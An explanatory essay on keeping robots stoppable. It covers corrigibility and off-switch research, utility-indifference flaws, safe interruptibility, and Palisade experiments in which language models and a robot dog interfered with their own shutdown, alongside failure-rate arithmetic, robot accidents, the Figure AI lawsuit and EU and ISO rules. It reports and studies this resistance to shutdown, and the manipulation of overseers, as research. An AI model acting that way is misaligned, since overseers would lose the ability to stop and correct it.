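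Even a model that responds quickly can misjudge when to act. In tests of finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres per second, stopping that late adds an extra 29 millilitres, which could overflow onto a resident's hand. A scale under the cup would be a simpler and more reliable way to decide when to stop.

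A judge can also make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner proposes something dangerous in 1% of its plans and a judge misses 5% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in 2,000 plans (0.01 × 0.05). But suppose half of the dangerous plans come from an error that both models make, such as taking a bottle of cleaning fluid for juice. The judge then approves all of those and 5% of the rest:

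0.005 + 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00525

That is about one plan in 190, or ten times as many. A judge from another company may help a little, unless the two models share training data. A barcode on the bottle would help more, because a barcode reader does not make the same mistakes as a vision model.

Finally, a robot that loses its network connection may also lose its judge, because the larger models that score best usually run in data centres. Google DeepMind makes a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, but its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes it as designed for general-purpose manipulation, which is a different skill from judging whether to hand an object over. Small models also did worse than large ones on ASIMOV-2.0. A robot without a connection should therefore refuse any request that needs careful judgement, including the one for the knife, and finish only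 errands that staff have approved in advance.

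## Will a robot accept being stopped?

A robot that refuses to hand over a knife has checked an order before acting on it. If the same software also receives the order to stop, it may check that order too, and might refuse it. An arm that runs 27 programmed steps cannot refuse in this way, because it never compares one action with another. The risk arises with robots that choose actions by how well those actions serve a goal.

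### Avoiding shutdown without a wish to survive

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on.

Suppose a care-home robot's planner gets 10 points for a delivered lunch and 0 for an undelivered one. On the usual route, a nurse stops the robot one time in five, so the route averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. A detour that avoids her loses 1 point for the delay and scores 9. The planner chooses the detour, as it would to get around a door that often jams, even though nothing in its calculation refers to survival.

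The planner can avoid being stopped only if it predicts stops and has some action that makes them less likely. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that simple machines are easy to program to shut down. They expect trouble from machines capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown button, blocking it, talking people out of pressing it, or building other machines without one. Choosing an emptier corridor to make a stop less likely takes much less intelligence than any of these.

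Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this argument looks at one goal at a time. A machine may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, which could outweigh the advantage of staying on. If the planner lost 5 points for avoiding someone who wanted to stop it, the detour would be worth only 4. But the designers would have to define "avoiding", and a planner might find that leaving while the nurse is in another room does not count. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties for this reason. They compare these penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread.

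### A stop inside the software and a stop outside it

A stop button can send a message to the program that plans the robot's actions, which then halts the motors. This works only if the program is running, receives the message and carries it out. A button can also open the circuit between the battery and the motors, so the motors lose power whatever the program does.

The outside circuit prevents the robot from refusing a stop, but the robot can still avoid one. It could keep away from the people who usually press the button, or stand with the button against a wall. A remote stop makes avoidance harder but depends on a radio link, so the robot should have both a button and a remote stop.

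A legged robot needs software to stop without falling, but that software can run on a separate computer that the planner cannot change. The planner then has no control over when the stop begins or when it must be finished.

### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the property of a system that does not resist being corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues require at least four things of such a system:

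1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new software or machines it creates.

This asks for more than a power switch. A corrigible robot with a loose stop button would tell a technician about it.

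Soares and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would give a machine no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. The obvious rule uses the normal task score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. In the lunch example, the planner's choice then depends on that fixed score:

| Points for shutting down | Usual route | Detour around the nurse | Frighten someone into pressing the button |
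|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

If the robot gets 0 points for shutting down, it avoids the nurse who could stop it. If it gets 20, it scores highest by alarming somebody into shutting it down. If it gets 10, the same as for delivering a lunch, it gains nothing by doing either. But 10 points is no longer the right amount as soon as the task changes, for instance when the robot picks up a second tray.

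The researchers therefore studied a score that adjusts itself, based on an idea by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. Let N be the task score, S the score for shutting down properly, and a the robot's action before anyone decides about the button. The total score is

N, if nobody presses the button

S + f(a), if somebody does

where f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E stands for the average the robot expects. f(a) gives the robot the task points it would otherwise have earned, minus the points it expects from shutting down. For any action, the robot then expects the same total with or without a press. Soares and colleagues proved that this robot shuts down when somebody presses the button and would not give up even a hundredth of a task point to change the chance of a press.

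### Where indifference fails

The same proof means that the machine will not give up even a hundredth of a point to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that writes the control software for heavy construction equipment. If making the equipment obey a stop command takes any time at all, the machine leaves that feature out, however dangerous the result, because the compensation f(a) rises to cover whatever the machine loses when a shutdown goes badly. Similarly, the care-home robot would not spend even a second reporting its loose button.

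Indifference also gives the machine a reason to press its own button. Suppose the machine earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the formula would give the same 10 after a press. The machine therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected score from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin. A machine that could not reach its own button might instead do damage after bad luck so that people would press it.

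Defining a proper shutdown is also difficult. Construction equipment that stops immediately may endanger people nearby, while safely dismantling half a building could take days. The robot with the tilted teapot poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

In 2015 Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a complete solution. They were studying a simplified model and did not expect to install this formula in a real machine. For present robots, the failure that matters most in practice is that the robot may neglect its stop button. Engineers can address this without changing the robot's goals by adding a separate circuit that tests the button every morning and keeps the robot switched off if the test fails.

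### What a robot learns from being interrupted

A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended to teach it that.

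"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learning system as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The interruption must temporarily replace the robot's chosen action, for example with "stand still". Whether interruptions distort what the robot learns depends on how it updates its estimates of each action's value.

Two standard methods differ in one term. After each action, the robot moves its estimate of that action's value towards

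- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action it actually takes

The number γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing immediately, carrying a box is worth 1, and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even if an interruption then forces the robot to stand still. Sarsa averages 0.9 for dry days and 0 for wet days, when the robot is interrupted, which comes to 0.45 if half the days are wet. If sorting indoors is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

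Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. During an interruption, its update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it. They also proved a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised learner that can handle a very wide class of environments. This counts against the claim that sufficiently capable learners must learn to resist interruption.

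The proofs assume that the robot tries every action in every situation again and again, which constant interruptions could prevent. They therefore allow the robot to ignore some presses of the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one permitted schedule, this probability is c/log(t) after t steps, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. In a care home every press has to work, so a maker should do this kind of training in simulation.

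Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action, can be made safe in the same way. Developers now commonly use such methods to train robots and language models. The result also covers only what a robot learns from its own interruptions, but a foundation model may have been trained on thousands of texts about off switches before it controls a robot.

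### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, the robot's only aim is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options are then worth:

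- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who allows good actions and prevents bad ones, and does strictly better whenever it thinks its action might be either good or bad. The robot learns something about the action when a person presses the off switch, but not when lightning cuts the power.

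People also make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability q, the robot expects from deferring

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Deferring to the nurse is worth more than the 2 points for acting at once only if she is right more than 60% of the time. It is worth 5 points if she is right 90% of the time, but only 1 if she is right half the time, in which case the robot would do better to bypass her.

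The 0.6 in this result is the robot's own probability that the action is good. More generally, if that probability is p, and p is at least one half, the same calculation shows that the robot defers only if q is greater than p, so the person has to be more reliable than the robot believes itself to be. For example, a robot that is 99% sure the action is good will bypass anybody who is right less than 99% of the time.

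Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The car has clear instructions, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether it was following them.

### How the result can break down

The robot's confidence has to be accurate. Suppose an action is good with probability 0.6, but the robot estimates 0.95, and the nurse is right 90% of the time. The robot acts at once and averages 2 points, when deferring to the nurse would have averaged 5. This is a realistic worry because Kim and colleagues found that foundation models' confidence matches their accuracy poorly.

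Making every robot less confident would also be a mistake. If an action has a 0.95 probability of being good but the robot estimates 0.6, it may defer to someone who is right 80% of the time. It then gets 7.5 points on average, instead of the 9 it would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and household robots have many.

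*The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a further condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised. If the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. A care-home robot that could read residents' records would have another way to learn what they want.

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that a machine is uncertain only about the questions its designers leave open. For example, a machine might be sure that its goal is people's inner satisfaction and unsure only about which drug produces the most of it. It would study the drugs carefully but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

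Even perfect judgement on both sides is not enough if the robot and the person know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a software assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

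| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person refuses on the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on the new one, where it is worth +2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the results are +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. The person is therefore best off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

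Similarly, a robot may have measured the temperature of a pan, while the nurse knows which resident is confused. If the robot could pass on everything it has observed, the nurse could safely make every decision, but a second or two is too little time for her to take in the data from its several cameras. Garber and colleagues also found that in some games, giving the person better information or allowing limited communication makes the best robot defer less.

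### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the earlier result more realistic by having the robot learn a person's preferences from her choices. If she reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Representing that uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot defers to her, but the requirement rules out a design in which the robot treats a network's single best guess as certain.

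*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With ordinary scores, a robot that loses 100 points for ignoring a stop instruction will ignore it once the rest of its work is worth more than 100 points. Under the proposal, the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction. It considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of work can outweigh an instruction to stop.

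Soares and colleagues warned that a machine that gives absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Benavoli and colleagues make that priority depend on what the person has said, which should help, since a robot that nobody has told to stop has nothing to obey. But then the rule may not cover the robot that took a detour before the nurse could say anything. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that this sort of priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

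*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the problem of unequal knowledge by reporting a proof that a suitably designed machine is corrigible in a single round of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. It also reports that the probability of a violation stays bounded over many rounds if the learning and planning errors are small. A proof is stronger than an argument from one example, but a robot maker would have to know how large those errors are in an unfamiliar building, which nobody can yet measure reliably for a large network.

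The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, a machine that expects a better outcome from staying on will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that expects a better outcome from being off will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad replies that the theorems show less about real machines than they appear to. He compares the situation to that of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop changes the situation because it gives a machine evidence that continuing would be harmful, and because the request matters in itself to a machine that respects people's wishes.

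Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which assumes that training places no limits on what a machine has learned about unfamiliar situations. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and that current AI models also carry over much of what they learn. This is only partly reassuring for robots, because their controllers often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

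Thorstad mainly asks whether machines would resist being stopped when continuing would destroy humanity. A care-home robot also has to stop when continuing would only bruise someone. That danger is much less obvious, so the robot has less reason to conclude from a request to stop that something is wrong.

Thorstad also warns that making agents accept shutdown can make them less useful. Cullen and colleagues trained simple simulated agents in 2026 to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes the reason to avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five, which lets it collect more coins. Such an agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. A household robot built this way might choose at random whether to return to its charger.

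*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes machines whose goal is to be shut down. The obvious objection is that they would manipulate people into doing it. The proposal's defenders argue that designers can overcome this problem, but relying on that is risky with an 80 kg robot, which could frighten someone into switching it off.

### Evidence from language models

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has run the largest experiments. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 language models a short list of maths problems in more than 100,000 trials. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on working. According to Thorstad's summary, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok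 4 from xAI interfered in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

When the user asked the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. With the instruction there, one model resisted in up to 97% of trials. This is a problem for robot constitutions, because developers would naturally put them in the system prompt.

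Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) reports a staged test in which a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the stop button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explain the results with maths problems better than self-preservation does. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which instruction took priority. When the researchers explained that shutdown had priority and how to comply, all three models stopped resisting. None resisted even when told that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown came after the task was finished. A machine that valued its own survival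 should have resisted in both cases.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an independent check of one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted being stopped in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with the clearer instructions. A resistance rate of a few percent with the clearer instructions could have gone unnoticed in only 100 runs.

In this experiment, at least, the evidence therefore points to unclear instructions rather than a wish to survive as the cause. But Russell's coffee argument doesn't depend on such a wish. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving as the argument predicts, and it would do the same to finish a robot's deliveries. The disagreement is about how far the clearer wording can be trusted. It works when someone has foreseen the conflict and written down which order comes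 first. In a care home, people give hurried and incomplete orders all day, and a nurse who shouts "stop" should not have to explain that this takes priority over delivering lunch.

The tests have other limits. They used models from 2025, and nobody would have been harmed whether the models stopped or continued. The tests are good evidence that stopping a robot should not depend on a language model's cooperation, but only weak evidence of how often a particular robot would resist.

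### Robots that refuse orders

Some roboticists want robots to refuse certain orders. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University described a robot that checks five things before it accepts one:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do the task now, given its other goals?
4. Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey?
5. Would the action break a rule, such as a rule against causing damage?

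In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid to walk forward on a table. The robot detected the edge and replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and it walked off the edge into his hands. The robot could explain its refusal and accept new information, but it would also have walked off the edge for a visitor who lied about catching it. A robot should not accept a spoken promise when somebody other than the speaker could get hurt.

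*The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and others showing that, when people make mistakes, a robot with a good model of what they want can serve them better by acting on that model than by following every order. This is a reasonable argument for refusing to bring a resident the wrong pills. But if it also applied to stop commands, the robot could continue whenever it judged the person to be mistaken, and a faulty robot may be most confident when it is wrong.

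The two kinds of refusal also have different consequences. A robot that wrongly refuses to fetch something usually stands still, while one that wrongly refuses to stop keeps moving. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 1 point for a late lunch, and ignoring a necessary stop costs 1,000 points for a broken hip. If p is the probability that the stop is necessary, obeying is better whenever

1,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

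which is true if p is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Even a confused resident who presses the button several times a day for no reason may be right more often than that. Designers can therefore settle the question in advance and exempt stop commands from refusal, so that the robot does not have to estimate p at all.

The calculation changes if stopping is dangerous. If a robot is helping a resident to her feet and would let go if stopped, an unnecessary stop could also lose 1,000 points, and obeying would be better only if p were greater than one half. If the robot is built to stop lifting but keep hold of her, this danger is removed and it can still obey at once. Its makers have decided beforehand how it stops, and it has no choice about whether to stop.

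This also suggests a better answer for the toddler in the car. A button that cut the engine on a motorway would be dangerous, but one that made the car pull over at the next safe place and call a parent could save a life if the child pressed it because of smoke in the back seat, and would do little harm if the child was only bored.

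## How can anyone show that the constraints work, and what does the law demand?

A stop button that the planner cannot override can still fail. An electrical contact inside it may weld shut, so that pressing the button does nothing, and people may not find out until they need it. Functional safety engineers set a limit on how often such dangerous failures may happen.

### How rare does a dangerous failure have to be?

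ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions on five performance levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, and level e is ten times stricter.

A dangerous failure can occur without causing an accident. The care-home robot could work for a month with a broken stop button and hurt nobody, as long as nobody needed to press it.

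Suppose one contact sticks shut once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times too often even for the lenient end of level d. The engineer fits two contacts, either of which can cut the power, and a circuit that tests both every 24 hours. If λ is the failure rate of one contact and T the time between tests, both stick in the same interval with probability (λT)². Dividing by T gives the rate per hour:

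λ² × T = (1/100,000)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹

That is one failure in about 400 million hours, better than level e requires. But the two contacts may also fail for the same reason, for instance because someone spilled soup into the button. If 2% of failures affect both contacts at once, the rate is

0.02 × 1/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

or one in five million hours, which is back in level d. Shared causes are about 80 times as frequent here as coincidences, so adding a third contact of the same make would hardly help. A better seal or a different type of switch would.

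### Why testing alone takes too long

A maker could skip this analysis, run finished robots and count the failures. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the maker needs a test so long that a robot with that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Rate to support | Hours needed without a dangerous failure | Time for 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day |
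|---|---|---|
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 188 days |
| One in ten million hours | 30 million | 1,875 days, or just over five years |

A single robot would need more than 5,000 years of testing to support the stricter figure. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required test time rises to about 47 million hours, which would take the 1,000 robots eight years.

Few makers go that long without changing their software. One that installs a new model every 60 days collects 960,000 hours on each version, enough to support a rate of about three dangerous failures per million hours, some 30 times worse than the stricter figure. The maker could also count hours from the old model, but only with a good argument that the new one is no more dangerous.

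The hours also have to include some dangerous situations. A robot that spends eight hours overnight in an empty corridor adds to the total, but those hours provide almost no evidence of how it behaves when a child runs in front of it.

Simulation is much faster. A thousand simulated robots running continuously at 50 times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in 25 days. But they would only find failures that the simulator can represent, and its programmers may not have thought of some, such as soup getting into the stop button.

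Large fleets could supply real operating hours. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). If each ran for 750 hours, together they would reach 30 million hours. But these hours would support a claim about robots among people only if the robots spent them among people, rather than dancing on a stage or packing boxes in a cage. The robots would also need to run comparable software, and somebody would need to record every failure.

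### Proving a small part

Testing a part takes far less time than testing a robot. To support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, an engineer needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 contacts running at once on a test bench accumulate in under two weeks. The engineer can then use that rate in the calculation with two contacts. The main reason to put the protective function in a small component, separate from the learned controller, is that it can be tested this way.

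Programs in that component need different treatment because a programming error, unlike wear in a contact, is there from the beginning and shows up whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. ISO 13849 therefore relies on careful specification, review and testing of safety software, which is feasible for a short program that compares a force with a limit.

The proof can show that the arm will not push harder than the limit, but it cannot show that the limit is right or that the learned controller makes the right decisions.

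The separation also disappears if the protective function depends on a learned network. Suppose the robot slows down only when a network detects a person in the camera image. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour, so a limit of one dangerous miss in ten million hours would mean one miss in 360 billion images. The comparison is crude because consecutive images are nearly identical, but it shows how far laboratory tests with a few thousand runs are from demonstrating such a low rate.

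A second copy of the network would miss the same people as the first, so the share of failures with a common cause would be close to 100% instead of 2%. A safety-rated laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures the distance to any object it detects. The robot then slows down for chairs as well as people, so its work takes longer, but there is much less to prove.

### What is known about accidents so far

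The public record on humanoids consists mostly of short videos. In 2025, a Russian humanoid fell over before it had walked ten feet, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. In 2026, a humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, according to a report in Mint.

A humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in 2026. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported that June that engineers claimed the robot was working "as intended". If they were right, no fault detector would have raised an alarm, and the mistake was to let a child stand within reach of a robot programmed to kick. A rope keeping spectators far enough away would have prevented the accident.

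In September 2026, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The incident is a good argument for a stop control that works from out of the robot's reach, and for a second one that another person holds.

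Adevărul also reports that after a customer pushed a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, the robot moved towards the customer and made kicking movements until employees stepped in. Its programming, a reaction to the contact or a person with a remote control could all have produced these movements, so the video does not show that the robot decided to attack. Investigators could probably identify the cause with a recorder like the one Winfield's group proposed.

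The makers' statement that they know of no serious injury is consistent with all of this. It is weak evidence of a low accident rate, because nobody has published how many hours the robots have spent close to people, and the public learns of near misses only if someone happens to film them.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

One safety engineer has described what he claims happened out of public view. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoids. He sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *‘Skull-Cracking Force’ (2025)* gives a detailed account of his allegations:

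- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- During a malfunction, a robot punched a steel refrigerator, left a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missed an employee.
- A robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.
- The company dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.
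- Employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or training, or a reliable emergency stop.

Gruendel also claims that Figure showed two prospective investors a thorough safety plan, then "gutted" it in the month the investment closed, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). Figure fired him in September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his most direct complaint, and cited a change in business direction.

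Figure denies this. A spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. His claims are one side's account in an employment dispute. According to the complaint, he had received a raise and a good review a few weeks before he was dismissed. This makes the company's explanation harder to believe, but it doesn't show that the robots were dangerous.

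A court may never decide the technical questions, because the case is about why he lost his job. An independent laboratory could settle some of them in a few days by measuring how hard the robot hits and testing whether its emergency stop works, but it would be much harder to determine how often the robot would hit someone.

### What makers claim

Nvidia, the American chip designer, is developing a safety system for humanoids as part of a framework called Halos. According to Business Report, it combines the robot's own computer, sensors around the workplace and software that keeps assessing the surroundings, so that one system can override another that has misread the situation. Nvidia also wants Halos to standardise how developers test robots before use and monitor them afterwards.

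Nvidia's Amit Goel said in the report carried by Mint that the robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often and in detail. This could prevent many unnecessary stops, since the safety computer need not halt an arm if the planner has signalled that the arm is about to turn away. But it conflicts with the reason for separating the two. If the safety computer accepts the planner's reports without checking them, the planner's mistakes will affect both systems. The planner should be able to request a slower or wider movement, but the safety computer should rely on its own sensors before it permits a faster or closer one.

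These are the company's descriptions, and neither article includes results from an outside test. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited an inspection laboratory that Nvidia runs for Halos. The accreditation is a useful independent check of the laboratory's competence, but it doesn't measure how often a robot with Halos fails to stop.

Simpler claims are easier to check. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, told the Wall Street Journal that they move at walking speed and don't grip with shattering force. A tester could check both claims in an afternoon with a stopwatch and a force gauge.

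A demonstration is much weaker evidence. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages* that a polished one shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. Erikk Cass of iMerit told him that makers should instead show how they learn from every failure, and that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting such data. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has a financial interest in this view. A maker could also learn from every failure and still have many, so a buyer should ask how many failures there have been as well as how the maker learns from them.

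### The standards for industrial and care robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the whole installation, including fences, grippers and sensors. The robot needs an emergency stop and a protective stop, which a gate or sensor can trigger. The new edition sets functional safety requirements for individual functions, adds security against tampering, and includes the limits on distance and force from ISO/TS 15066. The standard limits what a learned controller can make the arm do, but it contains no method for showing that the controller's decisions are good. It also does not apply to service robots or consumer products, so it would not cover the care home.

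ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that help people move. It deals directly with wrong decisions by the robot. The designer can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. When a foundation model makes the decisions, limiting the harm is usually the practical choice. Sárosi found in his review of humanoid research that work on adapting the key safety standards lags behind the technology.

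Both standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin of A3 told ZDNet Korea that companies follow standards once customers or regulators ask for certificates. This pressure works well for a factory owner who employs a safety engineer, but less well for a family that buys a robot online. ISO also reviews its standards only about every five years, while some robot makers replace their models several times a year.

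### European law

The European Union's old machinery law assumed that a moving machine had a driver or operator. An EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website listed further concerns, including software updates that change a machine's behaviour after it is sold and doubts about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before the sale. The new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), responds to all of these.

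The European Union's machinery regulation lists its safety requirements in an annex, with sections on emergency stops, protection against corruption, and failure of the power supply or communication network. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Losing power or the network must not create a danger or prevent the machine from stopping. Three more duties apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", as the regulation calls it. These machines may not act outside their defined task and space, and they must record the safety decisions their software makes. People must also be able to correct them at all times, which is the closest European machinery law comes to corrigibility.

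*The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that autonomous mobile machines must send information and alerts to a supervisor. They must also stay in a defined area, either by means of physical borders or by detecting obstacles.

Makers can assess most machines themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessment, two of which concern machine learning that performs a safety function. A humanoid that uses a learned network to decide when to stop for people would need an outside assessor. A humanoid that uses a learned planner but has ordinary electronics to limit what it does might not, so makers have a financial reason to choose this second design, which is also easier to prove safe.

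The term "self-evolving" is also open to interpretation. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in the customer's home, but it is debatable whether it covers a network that stopped learning before sale. The safer reading includes both, because an assessor has the same trouble inspecting either one.

The regulation does not apply to machines built specially for military or police use, or to research machines in temporary laboratory use. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules, and a maker might try to argue that a humanoid for housework counts as such an appliance. At trade fairs, companies may show machines that do not comply if they disclose this on a sign, but they must protect people during demonstrations. A similar duty elsewhere might have kept the child out of the robot's reach.

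Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state. They must be able to stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that July. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so Article 14 will not apply until then to AI that serves as a robot's safety component. EU lawmakers have also tried to avoid regulating the same machine twice, so some of these duties may apply to robots through the Machinery Regulation instead.

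### Weapons, and China's plans for humanoids

Different rules apply to armed robots. The 2023 edition of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area they intended, it must stop or request further instructions. The directive is unusually complete because it also treats lost communications, malfunctions, software errors, enemy interference and unforeseen situations as possible causes of failure. But nobody has defined "appropriate", and because the directive is internal policy, the department can change it or waive parts of it.

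China's industry ministry proposed a compulsory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. The standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on, and to ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would prohibit them from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier to help investigators after an accident.

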